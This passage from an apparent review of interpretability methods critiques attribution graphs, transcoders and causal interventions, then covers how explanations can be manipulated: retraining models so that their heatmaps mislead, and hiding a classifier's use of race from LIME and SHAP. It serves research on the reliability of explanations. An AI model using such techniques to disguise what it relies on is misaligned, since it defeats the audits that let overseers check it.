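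They also asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. By other means, they found three "correct answer" features that matter. They say the graph is "essentially useless" in many such cases.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that an attention pattern by itself doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular token. An attribution graph doesn't explain this either, but the gap is harder to notice among labelled boxes and arrows.

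Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of it. Before a head decides where to look, it computes a score for each pair of positions. This score is a product, so if we write both activations as sums of features, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

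Here $x_q$ is the activation at the attending position, and $x_k$ is the activation at the position it might attend to. The features in $x_q$ have strengths $f_i$ and directions $u_i$, those in $x_k$ have strengths $g_j$ and directions $v_j$, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. The full sum also has terms for biases and errors. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs to rank.

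On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' attention scores, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted other aunts' names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. These results explain the behaviour much better than the original graphs did.

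To work out which heads carried each edge, however, they had to stop edges from passing through several heads in a row. They did this by replacing transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so attribution through the feedforward steps is no longer linear. They warn that edges may now be harder to interpret or hold only very close to the prompt. The method also doesn't fully explain why a head attended to one position over another, because that depends on the scores of all the positions. Error nodes still hide how the model identified the correct option.

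Two other projects make attention sparse. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced the attention and feedforward steps of a two-layer transformer with sparse versions and recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of an edge's attribution score, but these simpler explanations don't describe the original model.

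### The same outputs by another route

Even with attention solved, a transcoder could produce the right outputs by different steps from the original model, just as different sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order. A transcoder that follows the same steps is mechanistically faithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he had underappreciated what changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, which even a strange set of features can do correctly, whereas a transcoder is meant to describe how the model computes its outputs, and this description can be false.

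His toy model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, which two simple units per number can do:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and outputs the whole answer for it. The original network has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favours the new feature because the list then needs one active feature instead of three.

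Suppose the memorising feature has strength $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$ and writes that number into the first three outputs. On the repeated list its strength is 1, so the outputs are correct. If we change the second number to 0.5, the original model outputs 1, 0.5 and 1. The memorising feature's strength falls to 0.5, so by itself it outputs 0.5 three times. A graph based on this feature would show all three inputs causing each output.

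The memorising feature makes each of the first three outputs respond to all three inputs, whereas in the original network each output responds only to its own input. The derivatives differ, so Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input) and the original network's. The memorising feature disappeared, though the remaining features were slightly off.

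Olah describes these results as preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because he expects superposition to add irrelevant detail to it. A transcoder might also learn to manipulate its derivatives.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in real transcoders and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features, whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron, also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. In late layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

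Most of the features that reappeared with a different random seed were also neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, and the layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting the positive and negative sides separately. In one of the two training set-ups, the other features often stayed close to their random starting directions.

A replacement model built from the strongest neurons, with one trained linear correction, reproduced the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. So low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has captured what matters for the model's behaviour.

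The other features may still be useful. Transcoders had a feature for 76 percent of the common two-word phrases tested, while single neurons had one for almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure whether the model represents such concepts, and their Jacobian test covers only tiny changes to the input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a test model whose feedforward steps are sparse by design. Transcoders recovered its true vectors better than SAEs did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6 percent higher. But transcoders assume sparse computation, so this model is a favourable case for them.

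### Deep circuits redrawn as shallow ones

Cross-layer transcoders carry an additional risk because a feature can write to later layers without passing through the steps between. Ameisen and colleagues saw this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and loses little if the model is only repeating the same information. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful if the interaction also occurs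 in the original model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows the problem in a network with a known circuit. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, including one feature for each of the four inputs where the answer is "true". A graph of this transcoder would show a one-step mechanism, but removing the second step from the real network breaks the answer.

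The shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty. In the usual design, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers adds roughly √4 = 2 to the penalty, while four separate features would add 4. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize writing to more layers.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder also had more active features in an early layer (13.8) than in the last layer (0.9). But it had the most in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, so computation hadn't all moved to the start.

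The ICML researchers also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B has to continue "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the output was connected mostly to features in the first two layers, which looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This suggests that the cross-layer graph missed a real part of the computation. However, nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoder might instead be adding steps that don't exist.

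Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

### Pruning can create a circuit

Pruning can mislead even when researchers don't use a transcoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained small models in which nearly all weights are zero, then pruned them to find a small circuit for each task. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work and found that the circuits were usually small and looked readable. But the same pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough to get more than 95 percent right,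 compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

The result resembles those of the saliency tests with shuffled labels. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things. Some nodes in the real tasks' circuits also changed meaning after pruning. For example, one node was active on male names in the full model, but in the circuit it was active on female names, with the opposite sign.

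The circuits also failed on new prompts. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning used only sentences with a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81 percent, but many pruned circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits relied on the shortcut, and the full model must have been doing something else.

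Attribution graphs should be less prone to this, because they drop the nodes with the least influence rather than search for the subset that gives the best answers. The researcher who ran these tests expects the same but says someone should check, especially for wrong predictions on unseen prompts.

### Graphs as hypotheses

People who build attribution graphs answer much of this criticism by describing them as a way to generate hypotheses. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend using a graph to find a possible mechanism, then testing it with interventions or other methods that target a specific claim. The advantage over probes and hand-designed patching is that researchers don't need to guess the mechanism in advance.

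They also report that several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph shows "Texas" features followed by features that promote "Austin", along with direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The results therefore don't depend on one company's code, but the groups share the same assumptions, including frozen attention.

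The review lists limits that interventions on a single prompt won't fix. A graph shows how the model computes 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show separate lookup features for particular combinations of digits, because transcoder training preserves information but not geometry. Both descriptions may predict the same sums, but only the helix description would explain the model's general method.

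Reading the weights directly doesn't solve this either. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold for every prompt, but because millions of features share the residual stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them.

Calling a graph a hypothesis is a good defence if researchers test the parts that could turn out false. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses interventions on transcoder features to check what each one does. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the work on planned rhymes sets two conditions in advance: a feature must represent the coming word before the model writes it and must affect which word the model writes. A graph with a box labelled "planned rhyme" could fail either condition.

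Ameisen and colleagues write that a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. But in their own tests, they mostly changed groups of features and checked whether the effect went in the expected direction.

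## Are causal interventions different in kind from saliency maps?

People who treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis, propose a circuit, or steer a model along a probe's direction all rely on interventions to test their claims. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions are often the final test of whether SAE features are meaningful. If interventions share the weaknesses of saliency maps, there are few other ways to test results from the newer methods.

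The argument that causal interventions don't repeat the failures of saliency maps has three premises: an intervention changes the model's state and doesn't just describe it, the researcher observes an effect that really happened, and that effect can contradict the researcher's hypothesis. All three premises are partly true.

### Changing the model's state

Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Hydra Effect*, using the notation of causal inference. The operation do(Z = z′) disconnects a variable Z from everything that normally determines it and sets it to z′. In a network, the diagram of the computation is also the causal diagram, whereas researchers in medicine have to guess which variables affect which. Researchers can also run the same prompt through a network twice, making a single change in the second run,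 so any difference between the two outputs comes from that change.

But saliency researchers were already intervening in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photos and measured how much worse the classification became. Even a gradient map can be tested by intervention, because it predicts how the score will change if someone brightens one pixel slightly.

The newer methods differ by intervening inside the network. Covering part of a photo changes only the input, so it can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input, however differently they work. Suppose one network computes 2(a + b) by adding the numbers and then doubling, and another doubles each number and then adds. For a = 1 and b = 3, both output 8. If we set the first hidden unit of each network to zero, the network that adds first outputs 0 and the one that doubles first outputs 6. Internal interventions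 can therefore distinguish between mechanisms that input tests can't, which is the strongest reason to think the newer methods are different in kind.

### When removing a part changes nothing

An intervention has a real effect, but on an altered model. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two values, a and b, which reach the output by separate paths, and both are 5.

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
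| None | 5 |
| Set a to 0 | 5 |
| Set b to 0 | 5 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 |

If either of two paths can produce the output alone, removing one at a time will have no effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither path matters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring one path after removing both would show that it can produce the output, but neither experiment shows by itself that the paths are redundant.

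Gradients have trouble here too. If b is 4.99 instead of 5, the gradient assigns all the credit to a, even though removing a lowers the output by only 0.01.

Testing paths in combination solves the problem for two paths, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Language models have a more complicated form of redundancy. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, then measured how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing the output should also disrupt later layers that use it. For most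 prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

When a layer is ablated, later layers compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Some late feedforward layers, which normally push the top answer's score down, also pushed less. These changes only partly made up for the ablated layer.

Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the score, layer 20 adds 1 and the late feedforward layers subtract 2, for a total of 3. After layer 18 is ablated, layer 20 adds 3 and the feedforward layers subtract 1, so the total is 2. Removing layer 18 therefore lowers the score by only 1, even though the layer contributed 4.

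Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might have explained such backups, but the developers hadn't used it on this model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found in GPT-2 small that backups can also be hard to detect by ablating parts one at a time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes the hydra effect as overdetermination, in which several causal pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. The paper distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many explanations fit the same data, and which it associates mainly with feature attribution, probes and SAEs. Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by allowing only simple probes, but they need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. In the model with two equal paths, "the output comes from a" and "the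 output comes from b" both pass a test that keeps only the named path. Causal methods can therefore also leave researchers with too many good explanations.

### The right answer by another route

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. This is a particular risk when researchers patch only one direction in an activation, as they often do because a model may spread a concept over many neurons. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B along $v$ gives

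$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training $v$ until patching along it changes the model's answers as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is always 0, and only the third passes x to the output.

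Now suppose the input is 1, and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. The ignored first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch copies part of that difference into the normally silent second unit.

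Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, where the model has to predict "Mary" and not "John". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. DAS found one in the feedforward step of layer 8, although earlier work had found that this step contributed little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while patching the step's entire activation increased it by 8 percent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent.

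A direction in the residual stream did much better. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching along directions, but they say it needs supporting evidence about the mechanism. They also say the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the feedforward steps.

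They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the model's weights. An edit can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why an earlier study found that such edits worked whether or not the fact seemed to be stored in the edited layer.

### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, objects to the word "illusion". It applies the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which carries the signal. Patching that unit's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of the unit's direction that the output weights ignore lowers the result to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer as well.

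Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the feedforward step flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They argue that the measure of preference can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often share a job, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

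In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this direction probably doesn't work for other pairs, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

I think Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test alone can't identify an illusion, and right to ask for new test examples.

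But their objection doesn't remove the problem, because a direction can pass the test on new examples and still work through a unit that the model never uses. In the toy network, the misleading patch gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "misleading" and "faithful" are somewhat arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They add that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feedforward step and the residual stream.

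In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) see the dispute as one about what explanations are for. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for predicting and controlling the model's behaviour, even if it works through a route the model doesn't normally use. But papers that report circuits usually claim to show how the model normally reaches its answer, and for that purpose the route matters.

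### Activations the model never produces

The silent unit in the toy network is active only when a patch puts the network in a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues showed that patches easily produce such states. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each coordinate is within its normal range, but the point is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

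They also compared natural and altered activations for three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and DAS. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution. Some published experiments go further and multiply feature values by as much as 15.

Moving an activation outside its natural distribution can be harmless. If a patch changes the activation only in a direction that later layers ignore, the output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, and they built a small network to show how this happens. The network's score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is always inactive on natural inputs. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B input, the score rose from 0 to 0.5,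 so the intervention seemed to work, but all of the 0.5 came from the third unit. When they moved the altered activation back into the natural range for class A, the score was no longer positive.

A patch can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the answer on others. In an extended version of the network, the same patch made the network choose class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others where the unpatched network would not have chosen C. Ruling this out would require testing every context.

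Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from unnatural patched states depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who says only that a direction can control the output doesn't need the patched state to be natural. For claims that do require natural states, they suggest adding a penalty to DAS training that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the activations closer without lowering accuracy. They caution that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

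### Planting a wrong mechanism

Nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

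where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention can still push the activation past $b$ and switch the unit on. To label each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

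The experiments included about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. Most used two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

Two scores that measure how far a patched activation lies from its nearest natural activations did poorly at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Their AUROCs never exceeded 0.62 on any task, and on the pronoun task they were worse than chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. On that task, the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

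After the patch, their own test limits each later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. Suppose a neuron stays between 0 and 2 whenever the model naturally answers "she". A patch drives it to 9, and the model prefers "she" by 4. If limiting the neuron to 2 cuts the preference to 0.5, most of that preference came from activity outside the neuron's natural range.

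| How the planted pathway acts | AUROC of the range test |
|---|---|
| Through new units, by strongly driving one existing neuron, or by driving 64 neurons | 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models |
| Through 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models |

Liu and Chen acknowledge that the high scores are partly built in, because those pathways produce the kind of activity the test looks for. The pathways that keep every neuron in range are the harder case because only the combination of activations is unnatural, as with the point (1, 1) outside the disc. A variant that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On Qwen's pronoun task it scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

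Trained directions were especially likely to rely on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range or used new units, between 81 and 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. This is expected, because DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired answer. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, with a modest loss of successes. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is strong, DAS in GPT-2 made little use of the planted pathways even without the penalty.

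Planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen also made DAS search outside the directions where the genuine signal was most likely to be. In one test on the largest Pythia model, they excluded the original DAS direction and just one main component of variation. DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes depended on out-of-range activity.

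Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In the same kind of restricted search on the verb task, 49 of 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism. Later layers may also distort the result by compensating when the test limits the neurons.

The near-zero rates in the other models are reassuring about only one kind of failure. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. Among interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, it caught 80 to 94 percent of those that pushed neurons out of range or used new units, but at most 2.6 percent of those that kept every neuron in range.

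### Can the hypothesis fail?

Interventions sometimes refute a hypothesis. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 has a direction that encodes which name came first, and the hypothesis failed at most of the locations they searched. Swapping activations along the best direction gave the predicted answer about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, but almost never at the input or output of any feedforward step. No attention head in layer 8 worked alone, although the heads together did. A saliency heatmap of the sentence could not have ruled out any of the locations that failed.

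These researchers use a test from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. For the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the algorithm might store whether the giver was named first or second. If we replace this variable with its value from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi" instead of "Juana". We then swap in the matching activations from that other sentence and check whether the network also answers "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

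But researchers also have to find the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs that produced the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and pick an activation that makes the network give that output. In that case, the map does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

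The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on Pythia models with the names task. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of its training, including before the first step.

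More flexible maps also erased apparent differences between a network's layers. In a small network trained to check whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, linear maps matched the algorithm well in early layers and much worse in the third, which could suggest that the network stores the intermediate comparisons early on. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The match for another algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map tested. Further experiments suggested that the maps weren't powerful enough, because the network's activations seem to contain the first item.

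Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test somewhat informative again. On the names task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, so the test distinguished it from a random network. But using linear maps means assuming that the model stores concepts as directions, and there is evidence that it stores some in other ways. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the dispute over probes, where a probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random labels. They note that probing researchers never agreed on how flexible a probe should be.

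Even with strict limits on the map, more than one explanation can pass. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

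When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. These networks are tiny, with two inputs, and a language model's varied training might rule out many alternatives. They accept that possibility but say someone would have to demonstrate it. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

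### What a successful patch proves

Suppose a researcher patches one activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in", and the model's output changes to "Paris". This shows that setting the activation to that value on that prompt is enough to change the output. The result doesn't depend on interpreting an image, and others can reproduce it exactly. A gradient map doesn't provide this kind of evidence, though covering words in the prompt would show something similar about the input.

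Researchers usually want to claim more than a patching result alone supports. To claim that the model normally uses this activation to recall the city, they need evidence that the patched state resembles one the model reaches by itself. To claim that no other part of the model stores the city, they have to rule out backups, which they can't do by patching this activation alone. To claim that the model follows a particular algorithm, they have to show that rival algorithms fail the same test.

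A successful intervention is weaker evidence for these claims when the researcher had more freedom in choosing it. Copying a whole activation from an ordinary prompt allows little freedom, and in Liu and Chen's unmodified models, none of the successes from such patches relied on out-of-range activity. Training a direction allows far more freedom, and a flexible non-linear map allows enough to find an algorithm in a network with random weights.

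## Can explanations from the newer methods be manipulated?

A researcher who searches widely enough for a direction to patch can get a misleading result by accident, but people can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Researchers found that they could drastically change a saliency map while keeping the model's answers nearly the same, either by slightly changing the input or by retraining the model.

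### Same photo, same label, different map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photos so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. The classifier's labels stayed the same and its confidence barely changed, but the heatmaps shifted to other parts of the picture. In a photo of a trailer truck, the alteration moved the heatmap's focus to a cloud above the truck. Even random changes of the same size replaced more than 70 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels on average, although the overall shape of the map survived. Integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate of the three methods tested.

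They also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training examples that affected it most. On average, only two of the top five examples stayed in the top five after a small change to a test photo.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photos so that their heatmaps showed a pattern chosen in advance, without changing the model's label for any photo. They gave a photo of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made one heatmap spell out "this explanation was manipulated". This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

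Their explanation starts with all the images that get the same score as a given photo. These images form a surface, and the gradient at each image points at right angles to it. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradients at two nearby images point in almost the same direction. If it is sharply curved, they can point in very different directions even though the score is identical. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the difference:

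$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two images with the same score, $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. For example, if the surface is a circle, its curvature is 1 divided by its radius. Moving 1 unit along a circle of radius 100 turns the gradient by about half a degree, while the same move along a circle of radius 0.5 turns it by about 115 degrees.

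A ReLU network's surface is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps by computing them from a copy of the network with rounded corners. The copy's maps were also harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad's averaging helped in much the same way. But a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

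### A retrained model with a harmless explanation

Retraining a model can distort its explanations for many photos, whereas altering a photo affects only one explanation. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that their heatmaps were misleading even on photos not used in the retraining. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. One retrained ResNet50 produced Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the picture's border, whatever the picture contained, on 97 percent of 10,000 test photos. Swapping the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine in pictures that contained both worked well on one classifier but almost never on another.

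Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed what the network relied on. Altering the pixels that the original map ranked highest harmed the retrained model's predictions about as much as the original model's. Altering the new map's highest-ranked pixels did less harm than altering random pixels. The network was therefore still using much the same parts of the photo, and the new map was wrong. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method that passes those tests can still mislead when the model has been manipulated.

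*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why this is possible. Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in all real data. A model that computes $x_1$ and one that computes $x_1 + 100x_2$ then give identical scores on every real case, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). A map of the second model's gradient would show $x_2$ as by far the most important input, even though it has never affected a decision. Real photos fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which leaves a lot of room to change a model's gradients without changing its answers on real photos.

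LIME and SHAP alter parts of an input, observe how the output changes, and fit a simple model to the results. The altered inputs often look unlike real data, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can behave differently on them. They started with a classifier that used race alone to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. After they altered it, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, though the classifier still made the same decisions. SHAP was harder to fool: race no longer ranked first for 84 percent of defendants, and the altered classifier agreed with the original on 91 percent of decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses the same datasets and set-up to test a new explanation method.

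### Feature visualisations that show something else

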